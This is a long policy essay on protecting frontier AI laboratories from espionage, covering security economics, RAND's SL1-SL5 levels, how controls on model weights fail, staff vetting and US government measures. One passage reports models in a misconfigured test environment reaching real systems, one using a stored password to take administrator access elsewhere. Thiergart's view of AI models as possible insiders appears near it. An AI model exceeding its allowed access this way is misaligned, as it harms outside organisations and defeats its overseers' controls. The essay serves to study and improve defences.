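The best amount to spend on security may be far below the ceiling. In the first class with *β* = 1, it is never more than 25% of the expected loss. If security is expensive enough, the best amount is zero. It is also zero in Gordon and Loeb's second class when the information is extremely vulnerable. In one of their examples, extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. A company that expects a leading state to break in regardless of its security may therefore have little commercial reason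 to spend money on stopping it.

### When the 37% ceiling does not hold

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied to every reasonable function, and later work showed that it does not. Hausken found the first exceptions by changing the model's assumptions about how risk falls. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson later found cases within the original conditions in which a firm should spend up to half of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the fraction could come close to 100%. In our example, the ceiling rises from $0.74 billion to $1 billion under the original conditions, or to nearly $2 billion with that condition relaxed.

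In his examples, a certain sum buys complete or nearly complete protection, so the last dollars remove a larger share of the remaining risk than the first. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independently proving that the 37% ceiling does hold if *S* is "log-convex" in *z*, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

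It is hard to say which case better describes a laboratory. Installing software updates and restricting access probably bring diminishing returns. But if an attacker needs only one way in, closing the last few gaps may matter more than closing the first few. Willemson saw no reason to think that Gordon and Loeb's functions describe any real system.

Large fixed costs also raise the ceiling. If a laboratory has to spend $0.5 billion on a new secure facility before any further spending helps, the ceiling in our example becomes $1.24 billion. The company may also decide that the project isn't worth it.

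The model also holds the chance of an attack constant, although spies respond to defences. If a laboratory cuts the chance that a $1 billion operation succeeds from 20% to 5%, the gain the attacker needs to break even rises from $5 billion to $20 billion. The attacker may then choose another target, so the laboratory benefits more than the model shows. The public benefits less if the attacker turns to a less secure laboratory with a similar AI model.

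Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of "national/public assets". People who worry most about stolen models think both exclusions apply.

### Losses that fall on the public

If criminals or a hostile state used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the laboratory would bear only part of the damage. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) points out that when some of the losses fall on others, companies can rationally spend less on security than society would want.

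To see the size of the difference, suppose a theft would cost the company $20 billion and the public a further $80 billion, and the chance of theft is 10% before any extra spending. The table uses Gordon and Loeb's first class with *β* = 1, and each cell gives the best amount to spend and the chance of theft that remains.

| Spending that would halve the risk | Counting only the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
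|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.27 billion; 1.6% | $0.66 billion; 0.7% |
| $500 million | $0.50 billion; 5.0% | $1.7 billion; 2.2% |
| $2 billion | Nothing; 10% | $2.5 billion; 4.5% |

The last row is the most worrying. When protection is expensive, as it probably is against a leading state, the company's best choice is to add nothing, while the public would want it to spend $2.5 billion. A well-run company could make this choice, and nobody could tell from its total budget.

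Competition makes the problem worse. Aschenbrenner calls laboratory security a tragedy of the commons, because a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown may fall behind rivals that don't, even if the country would be better off if they all did. Customers can't easily reward the careful laboratory either. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, firms spend too little on security because clients can't see how much they are getting. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses.

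Gekker and colleagues want public money for security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach RAND's highest level of defence. The case for such proposals depends on who bears the losses, so it applies to rich laboratories as well as poor ones.

### Fair uses of the comparison

The budget comparison is good evidence about what a laboratory can afford. Anthropic's operating costs in fiscal 2026 were probably about $40 billion. The $0.74 billion ceiling in our example is about 2% of that, and the $2.5 billion that the public might want spent is about 6%. A company of this size can't credibly claim it lacks the money for serious security, though it may say the spending isn't in its commercial interest. A laboratory with a budget of $200 million could also credibly say it lacks the money.

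The comparison also fairly conveys how large these companies have become. It doesn't predict whether espionage would succeed, because a state with a CIA-sized budget could pay for a billion-dollar operation against a laboratory that could pay for a billion-dollar defence. To judge a laboratory's security, someone who hears that it outspends the CIA would still need to know how much of the money goes on security and whether anyone with a state's skills has tried to break in.

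## Judging whether a laboratory's defences are adequate

Outsiders can't test a laboratory's defences by trying to steal its models, so they have to judge the defences from descriptions. RAND's 2024 report on model weights offers a scale for this. Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and listed the measures they would expect a laboratory to have at each. Each level is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number.

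### From SL1 to SL5

| Level | Should withstand | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Passwords backed by a second check, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, a watch on every copy, staff training, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, narrow interfaces, approval by two people, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
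| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no phones nearby, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or tamper-proof hardware for the weights, armed guards, nobody working alone, a short list of trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

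Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed.

Reaching a level does not guarantee protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. SL2 also does not cover insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks at that level, so a laboratory at SL2 could keep out most hackers and still lose documents to an employee like Ding.

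Nevo and colleagues thought that laboratories could do most of the urgent work within about a year, including reducing the number of copies of the model weights, limiting who can reach them and starting a programme against insider threats. They gave no separate date for SL4, but some of its measures may require a laboratory to change how its data centres are built. They considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and roughly estimated that the missing measures would take five years, until 2029. A laboratory that may soon need a high level should therefore start on the slow measures before it finishes the lower levels.

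The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same laboratory had reached SL4.

### How controls on the weights fail

A laboratory that keeps its weights in three places can guard all three. If researchers copy the weights from server to server, some copies will end up on servers that nobody monitors, and a thief needs only one badly protected copy. Stray research copies are fairly easy to remove. It is harder to reduce the number of copies used to serve customers, because a popular model has to run on many machines, often in other companies' data centres.

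At SL3, staff work with the weights through a narrow interface. A researcher can send the model text and read its reply, or run a training step, but can't open the file that holds the weights. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. Even a function that returns a single number from the file could leak the weights if someone called it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models give full access to the weights, so a laboratory would have to replace those tools or use them only in an isolated room.

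Under the SL3 benchmark, up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 can make copies. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Encryption protects model weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before use, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip keeps the decryption key inside a protected area, runs only code that the laboratory has checked and signed, and outputs only the model's answers. An intruder who takes over the rest of the server finds encrypted data.

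The experts overwhelmingly wanted confidential computing, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware and were not ready for large-scale use. Confidential computing also fails if the signed code has a flaw. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 paper ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so much work evidently remained.

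If two people have to approve every sensitive change, bribing one engineer is not enough. This control fails when the second person approves without reading, or when the system has an override for emergencies. An intruder who controls two employees' laptops can also give both approvals overnight. For SL4, Nevo and colleagues add a delay of at least 24 hours, so other people have time to see the change and block it.

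Staff can also believe a control is on when it is off. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that an error had left a testing environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable web access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Four of its models reached real computer systems, and one used a stored password to become an administrator on another organisation's system. The environment was for cybersecurity tests, not for storing weights, but a similar mistake on a machine that held weights could undo its isolation.

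### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Sending a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit.

The table also includes a much stricter limit, Nevo and colleagues' example for SL4, which caps the data leaving in a year at 5% of the size of the weights. For a terabyte file, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second. The notebook has 100 pages of 2,000 characters each, or 200 kilobytes.

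| Highest outgoing rate | Whole file (1 terabyte) | Reduced file (100 gigabytes) | Notebook (200 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days | 1.6 seconds |
| 13 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years | 2 minutes |

The limit gives the defender time. If the security team has a 5% chance each day of noticing the transfer, it has about a 5% chance of catching a thief who needs 22 hours and a 99% chance of catching one who needs 93 days (1 − 0.95⁹³). This assumes that each day's chance is independent. If the thief has found a channel that nobody monitors, the team may be no more likely to notice the transfer in the third month than on the first day. Even then, a 93-day wait uses up most of the four-month lead that the best closed models recently had over open ones.

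The table has a column for the reduced file because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. He can store each number less precisely or take only part of the model. Nevo and colleagues advise laboratories to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

The limit also has to cover all users together. In one of the report's examples, up to 50 approved researchers have accounts, and each can take out one gigabyte of output a month. An intruder would need 83 years to remove a terabyte through one account, but 20 months through all 50, or two months for the reduced file.

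Strict output limits interfere with ordinary business. An installation that generated 10,000 tokens a second for customers would use up a yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes, or about 12.5 billion tokens at four bytes each, in about two weeks. This helps explain why some of the experts thought output limits extremely useful while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

None of the limits in the table would prevent the theft of the notebook. Even the strictest would delay it by only two minutes, and an employee could carry the notebook out of the building or memorise the important page.

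### Compartments for secrets that people can remember

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, with insight security levels from ISL1 to ISL5. Its central principle is to divide people, documents and systems into compartments so that few employees know a whole method.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a training method has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of passing it to a spy. The chance that at least one of them passes it on is 22% if 500 people know the method and 1.5% if 30 people know it.

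ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice and impose little burden. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and separated networks. ISL4 and ISL5 require shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory might not manage all of this without the government's help. It can choose different levels for different assets, such as ISL4 for weights and ISL2 for methods. But it can't neglect the weights, because someone who has them can work out some of the methods.

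OpenAI calls its compartments "information tenting". While it was developing o1, other employees needed permission to discuss the project with the people working on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

Compartments work badly where the information comes together again. Someone has to combine the separate improvements into one training run, and executives have to hear about all of them to decide what to do next. A microphone in a meeting where the improvements are discussed together can pick up what a spy would otherwise need several recruits to collect. OpenAI had been using compartments for more than a year when its staff found the recorder in the executive conference room.

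### Vetting and watching staff

Background checks cover all employees at SL3, and staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. These checks should catch some false identities and undisclosed debts, but they are less likely to catch someone with a clean record whom a foreign service recruits or threatens after he is hired. According to CBS News, Anthropic's prospectus warns of both applicants with false identities and pressure on existing employees to share sensitive data.

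Screening for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its screening flags 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 250 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged will be spies. The laboratory can't dismiss all of them, and an investigator who has cleared the first hundred may check the rest less carefully.

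Other employees may notice warning signs that screening misses. Nevo and colleagues cite a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking protected information. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A laboratory benefits from what staff notice only if they know whom to tell and trust that person to be fair.

A laboratory can also plant a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a reason to open and wait for someone to try. Many experts doubt that such traps work, and the traps do not catch an employee who steals only what he handles every day.

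### Promises, practice and outside checks

Companies describe their security in policies that they write and can revise. Anthropic's policy includes the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which it first applied to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It did so as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model required the standard. A later Anthropic risk report still lists weight security among the protections for ASL-3 models.

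The most informative part of such a policy is its list of attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, quotes the list for ASL-3, which covers criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic considered sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, out of scope. In RAND's terms, this is roughly SL3 without the most dangerous insiders. A company could fully meet this standard and still be unprepared for an intelligence service that specifically targeted it.

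The post argues that the policy also committed Anthropic to withstanding corporate espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That would be very hard, because Anthropic runs Claude on machines that some of these companies own. The argument depends largely on whether a cloud company's employee with access to those machines counts as a sophisticated insider, and readers of the policy disagreed about that. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

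OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

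Reports of what the companies actually do come mostly from the companies themselves or from people who know their plans. Several of the items below come from the Financial Times' account from November 2026, which Constantin summarises.

| Company | What it has promised | What it reportedly does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protection, with stronger measures for more dangerous models | Sweeps offices for hidden devices, vets staff, hires from US intelligence for roles that watch for internal risks |
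| OpenAI | Safeguards that depend on a model's capability | Compartments, biometric access, turnstiles, systems kept offline unless someone approves a connection |
| Google DeepMind | Levels broadly matched to RAND's scale | Warns staff about spies |
| Meta | No comparable public commitment on Meta's restricted building | Keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit |

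A laboratory's costly actions are better evidence about its defences than its descriptions of them. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and other secrets, according to NDTV's account of the S-1. A company about to sell shares would not do that lightly. The delay also suggests that Anthropic considered its existing defences inadequate for the new model.

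Accounts of failures also help in judging defences. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path to some of Anthropic's models that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had taken weights or customer data. The responders did well to act so quickly, but the length of time the path stayed open matters more to anyone worried about a patient spy.

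Independent checks are the weakest part of the public record. OpenAI and Anthropic hold common commercial certifications, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which an outside auditor checks that a company has suitable controls and follows them, but doesn't attempt the attacks an intelligence agency would. There seems to be no published audit that places a frontier laboratory on RAND's scale. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that the field had no settled way to audit them.

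### Where laboratories probably stand

In a talk on 30 May 2025, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart gave a rare public estimate of how secure frontier laboratories are (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She said that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that perhaps a few of the most advanced had begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She based this on her own dealings with the companies and said that none of them states its level publicly.

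Her estimate may have been generous to some laboratories. In the same talk, she said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. The SL2 benchmark requires weights to stay on servers, so a laboratory that allowed this hadn't met SL2.

The estimate is now 18 months old. Laboratories have since reported tighter controls, which should have raised their levels. But a level depends on which attackers a laboratory can stop, and AI models have made skilled hacking much cheaper over the same period. Even if its defences have not changed, a laboratory that could withstand most lone professionals in 2025 may not withstand the same people using a capable model.

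A reasonable guess is that the best-defended laboratories in late 2026 meet SL3 and have some SL4 measures. No public evidence justifies a higher estimate. Anthropic's published standard did not aim to stop a targeted state operation, and no other laboratory has shown that it can stop one.

### The SL5 Task Force

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The group had about 40 members from across the industry in May 2025. It wants to give American laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028, which is a year earlier than RAND's rough estimate implies. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short overview of the field, reports that the group has been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

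In her talk, Thiergart mainly argued for making systems radically simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker another possible way in. She doubted that a company could reach SL5 without help from the cloud providers, the government and the other laboratories.

She also left open whether a laboratory at SL5 could serve customers. Nevo and colleagues hoped to solve this with hardware that lets out only a model's answers, but in 2024 they knew of no existing example. They expected such devices to need efficient data exchange with one another and close integration with the systems that train and run the model, which is hard to achieve with a seal that nobody can break.

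Thiergart would also treat AI models as possible insiders, since a model working inside a data centre may have access that few employees have. Anthropic's testing failures make this seem less far-fetched than it may have in 2025.

### What tighter security costs

Compartments slow research because people can't learn from work they aren't allowed to know about. Two teams may run the same expensive experiment, or one may spend a month on a problem that the other has already solved. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartments typical of US government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. She also thought it would be very hard to persuade engineers to move to remote data centres, although the move would make both the engineers and the data centres easier to guard.

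At SL4, a laboratory may have to replace familiar tools, because it runs only software that has passed a thorough review. Nevo and colleagues expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail that review because they depend on so much other code, and securing them or building substitutes would take a very large effort. Delays can also hurt a laboratory commercially. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

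Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find mistakes. A laboratory that publishes less gives outside researchers less to check, and compartments may keep its own safety staff from learning about a risky project. Giving a few safety researchers access across compartments can solve part of this problem, but it makes them very attractive targets.

Staff may resent a company that searches their bags, records their work and investigates 250 innocent people to find four spies. Some will leave, perhaps for a competitor, taking what they know. Others will stay but stop reporting colleagues' odd behaviour because they don't want to put a friend through an investigation, and the laboratory can then lose one of its better sources of warning.

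These burdens are much lighter at the lowest security levels. Encryption, updates, strong passwords and a record of every copy hardly slow research, so a frontier laboratory has no good excuse for lacking them. SL3 takes more effort, but it is the lowest level meant to deal with insiders, who were involved in most of the known cases. SL4 and SL5 require a real sacrifice, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model or method would be if stolen.

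### Questions for an assessor

A laboratory can reasonably refuse to publish the details of its defences, because spies would read them. It can still share them with an assessor who has promised to keep them secret, and it can answer some of these questions in public.

| Question | A poor answer |
|---|---|
| Which attackers do you expect to stop, and which do you leave out? | "We take security extremely seriously." |
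| How many copies of the weights exist, and who can make another? | A figure that leaves out research copies or cloud providers |
| At the highest rate you allow, with all accounts combined, how long would a reduced copy take to leave? | A limit per user, or a time for the full-sized file |
| Who knows a whole training method, and how do you protect the places where they discuss it? | "Everyone has signed a confidentiality agreement." |
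| How long did your last serious security failure go unnoticed? | Only the time it took to fix |
| How many people work on security, and can they stop a release? | A total that includes people who mainly do other work, or "they advise the leadership" |
| What have you delayed or given up for security? | "Nothing." |
| Who last tried to steal the weights, with what help, and how far did they get? | A certificate, or a test that excluded offices, suppliers and staff accounts |

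An assessor can compare some answers with RAND's benchmarks. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, so it would need a security team of at least 265.

The answer about attempted theft matters most. For a serious test, Nevo and colleagues would give an elite outside team plenty of money, the system's designs and code, and an employee's login. By SL4, the testers should also have experience with foreign intelligence services, and the laboratory should keep software running next to the weights to test constantly whether data can be sent out. A test in which such a team got halfway to the weights, and after which the laboratory can show what it repaired, is more reassuring than a perfect result against testers who were allowed to attack only the website.

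## Deciding what governments should do, and whom laboratories may hire

Even a laboratory that does well in such a test can't intercept a foreign service's orders, arrest its officers or expel its diplomats. The US government can, and during 2026 it offered laboratories more help than before. Most of this help is voluntary, and outsiders know little about how much has reached them. Governments also influence whom a laboratory may employ, a harder question because so many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China.

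### What a company can't buy

A laboratory can watch its own network and buy reports on known hacking groups, but it can't intercept a spy service's messages to learn that one of its engineers is a target. In June, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, stage mock attacks on AI systems with the companies, and help protect data centres. The NSA works through its AI Security Center. The deadline passed in October at the latest, but we know of no public account of which companies joined or what they received.

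A different body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps with software flaws. It keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, as a subcommittee chairman explained in the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register, also provides for a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can look for software flaws and coordinate repairs. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the clearinghouse and the partnerships are voluntary. The clearinghouse should help protect laboratories from hackers, but won't protect them from a recruited employee.

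Secret intelligence is of little use to a company unless someone there has the security clearance to receive it. The government grants clearances after investigating a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A company can sponsor employees who need classified information for government work, but it can't clear them itself. Its model weights are trade secrets, not state secrets, so an engineer who guards them but does no government work would not normally qualify. The vetting help in Trump's memorandum could partly fill this gap, because an agency can check a name against records that employers can't see. The CIA also gives its staff lie-detector tests, which a 1988 law stops most private employers from using routinely.

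The FBI can get a warrant to search an employee's home or read his messages, and it can run its own operations. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing, and later asked him for technical details of jet engines. GE could have dismissed the engineer, but it had no means of catching Xu. With the company's help, the FBI guided the engineer's replies and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

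A government can also retaliate by expelling diplomats, refusing visas, restricting exports or freezing assets. In 2026 the US Treasury announced the first sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property, according to Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage*. The State Department has also sanctioned Linwei Ding's business network. Sanctions can badly hurt a start-up that needs foreign banks and customers, but they probably matter much less to a spy service.

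### New task forces and an old one

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role, which gives it until about the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that Trump did not say in his announcement what authority the group would have.

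After the group's first meeting, Clayton called commercial and state espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable. He cited the recorder at OpenAI but did not claim that a state was behind it. The group set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement.

For espionage, the work on incident reporting may matter most. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the intruder in its staff forum in 2023. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, requires a developer to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a spy service could steal a model without the laboratory having to report it under that law. We think laboratories should have to report serious intrusions to the government in confidence. Investigators could then see whether the same attacker had broken into several companies, without the attacker learning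 what they knew.

When the FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer accused of planting the recorder, its director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", as quoted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The statement is hard to assess without knowing how many agents work on the problem.

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases, recommends priorities, and can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI investigation and before they file charges. The FBI and the department's National Security Division belong to it. Its remit is much broader than espionage and includes fraud and other misuse of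 AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force's impact "remains to be seen".

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force focused more directly on stolen technology. The Biden administration created it in 2023 to stop foreign adversaries from acquiring advanced American technology, and prosecutors worked through it when they first charged Ding in 2024. The Justice and Commerce Departments ran it together, so prosecutors worked alongside the officials who enforce export controls. The Trump administration has reportedly disbanded it, and all the listed members of Blanche's task force come from the Justice Department. If the report is right, the two departments will need another way to work together on cases in which someone steals a chip design and then smuggles the chips.

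### What former officials asked Congress for

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials asked for more intelligence resources to protect AI companies.

| Witness | Background | Main point about espionage |
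|---|---|---|
| Frank Cilluffo | Homeland security official under George W. Bush | Counterintelligence needs rethinking, because private companies now hold much of what China's spies want |
| H. R. McMaster | National security adviser in Trump's first term | Counterintelligence has fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism took its resources |
| Ben Buchanan | White House adviser on AI under Biden | More private companies are targets, AI can help to detect spies, and the US should enforce limits on chip exports more strictly |
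| Seth Jones | Former official at US Special Operations Command | Many individual states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying |

Buchanan's point about chips is relevant to theft because stolen weights are worth less to someone who lacks the chips to run them. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who testified to the same committee after Buchanan, cites estimates that the Chinese company Huawei may produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States.

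Feith also made the most detailed proposal. He wants the government to give laboratories classified warnings, help with vetting and investigations, and quick support after a break-in. In return, laboratories would have to meet serious standards for monitoring, access and suppliers. We prefer this bargain to free help alone. A company has good reason to accept a free warning about hackers but may still decline to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public.

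He would extend some help to smaller companies once their technology becomes important enough to attract spies, a point he calls the "counterintelligence threshold". A 300-person laboratory that unexpectedly finds a much cheaper way to train models would cross it almost immediately, and may be badly prepared. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that some of the smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all".

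Trump's recent orders on quantum computing give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect that research from spies. According to Defense One, the White House has no equally dedicated framework for AI. A laboratory that suspects a spy could reasonably call the FBI, the NSA or CISA, and an order naming one of them as the first contact would cost very little.

Members of Congress can also question the companies directly. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to five companies on 30 September 2026, and we know of no published replies. A company can ignore a letter from a congressman, but it takes a legal risk if it ignores a subpoena from a congressional committee.

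### Advice from a spy service in Britain

The National Protective Security Authority, part of Britain's security service, MI5, mainly advises organisations outside government. It publishes free guidance on vetting, insiders, buildings and foreign investors. Its Think Before You Link campaign teaches people to recognise spies who pose as recruiters on networking sites. In 2023 the head of MI5 said that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

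Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, similarly says that foreign intelligence officers now use fake consulting firms and AI-generated personas. According to Mondaq, they may first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and later for company secrets.

The British authority can base its advice on what MI5 knows without publishing the intelligence behind it. Small companies can also find the authority easily. But companies can ignore its advice, so the authority doesn't solve the problem when a laboratory knows what to do but would rather not pay for it.

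### The case against hiring foreign nationals

Approaches like those can work on people of any nationality, but much of the American debate is about foreign staff, especially Chinese nationals. Some Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that foreign staff could expose a company's research and partners even if nobody stole a whole model, according to Mint. Proposals range from better background checks to limits like those in defence work.

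The argument for limits on hiring begins with the access employees have. An employee who is allowed to read a file doesn't have to break the controls that keep outsiders from it. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that insiders are hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". A company that can't reliably detect spies after hiring them has a reason to be more selective about whom it hires.

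The other part of the argument is coercion. An authoritarian government can threaten an engineer's parents, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even an engineer who is loyal to his employer may give in. Companies would be foolish to ignore this risk out of politeness. People who believe Coxon's claim that spies are already inside OpenAI and Anthropic will find the risk more urgent.

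However, nationality is only a rough guide to who can be coerced through their family. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai is as exposed to this pressure as a Chinese citizen whose parents live there, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A company worried about coercion should therefore ask about relatives and contacts.

### Whom the rules would have kept out

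Two main kinds of rule limit who can do defence work. Security clearances go only to citizens, with rare exceptions. The export rules for military technology are looser and let lawful permanent residents, who count as "US persons", see controlled designs without a licence.

Each rule would have excluded only some of the people accused in the best-known insider cases. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies the charge against him. It would have admitted Xiaoqing Zheng of General Electric and Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter, both American citizens. The looser rule would also have admitted Alfozan, a permanent resident. Four cases are far too few to measure how well either rule works, but they show that insiders can be citizens.

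A laboratory also can't adopt the stricter rule on its own. Federal law forbids employers to prefer citizens over most permanent residents and refugees unless a law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. Civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin. If certain jobs should be limited to citizens, the government will have to impose that requirement and defend it.

### The cost of excluding researchers from China

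MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the most widely quoted count of where AI researchers come from. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published in 2024, covers researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. MacroPolo treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

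MacroPolo based its 38% on the country of each researcher's first degree, so the figure includes people who have since become Americans. It also includes university researchers and may miss laboratory staff who no longer publish, so it is not the share of Chinese nationals at frontier laboratories. Still, a company that lost even half that share of its researchers would fall behind, and a spy service would struggle to do as much damage.

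Some of the people it lost would work for competitors or for China. The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The government held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile development.

At a House hearing in April 2026, lawmakers and experts accused China of stealing technology but also warned that American immigration and research policies could be holding back innovation (Quaggin, 2026). *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at another hearing in June cautioned against broad measures aimed at China. Legis1 quotes John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, who named the Justice Department's China Initiative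 as one of several episodes after which "Asian Americans were treated as suspects in their own country".

### What the China Initiative achieved

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It had some successes, and the department counted the conviction of Xu, the intelligence officer arrested in Belgium, among them.

Over time, though, prosecutors brought more cases against academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.

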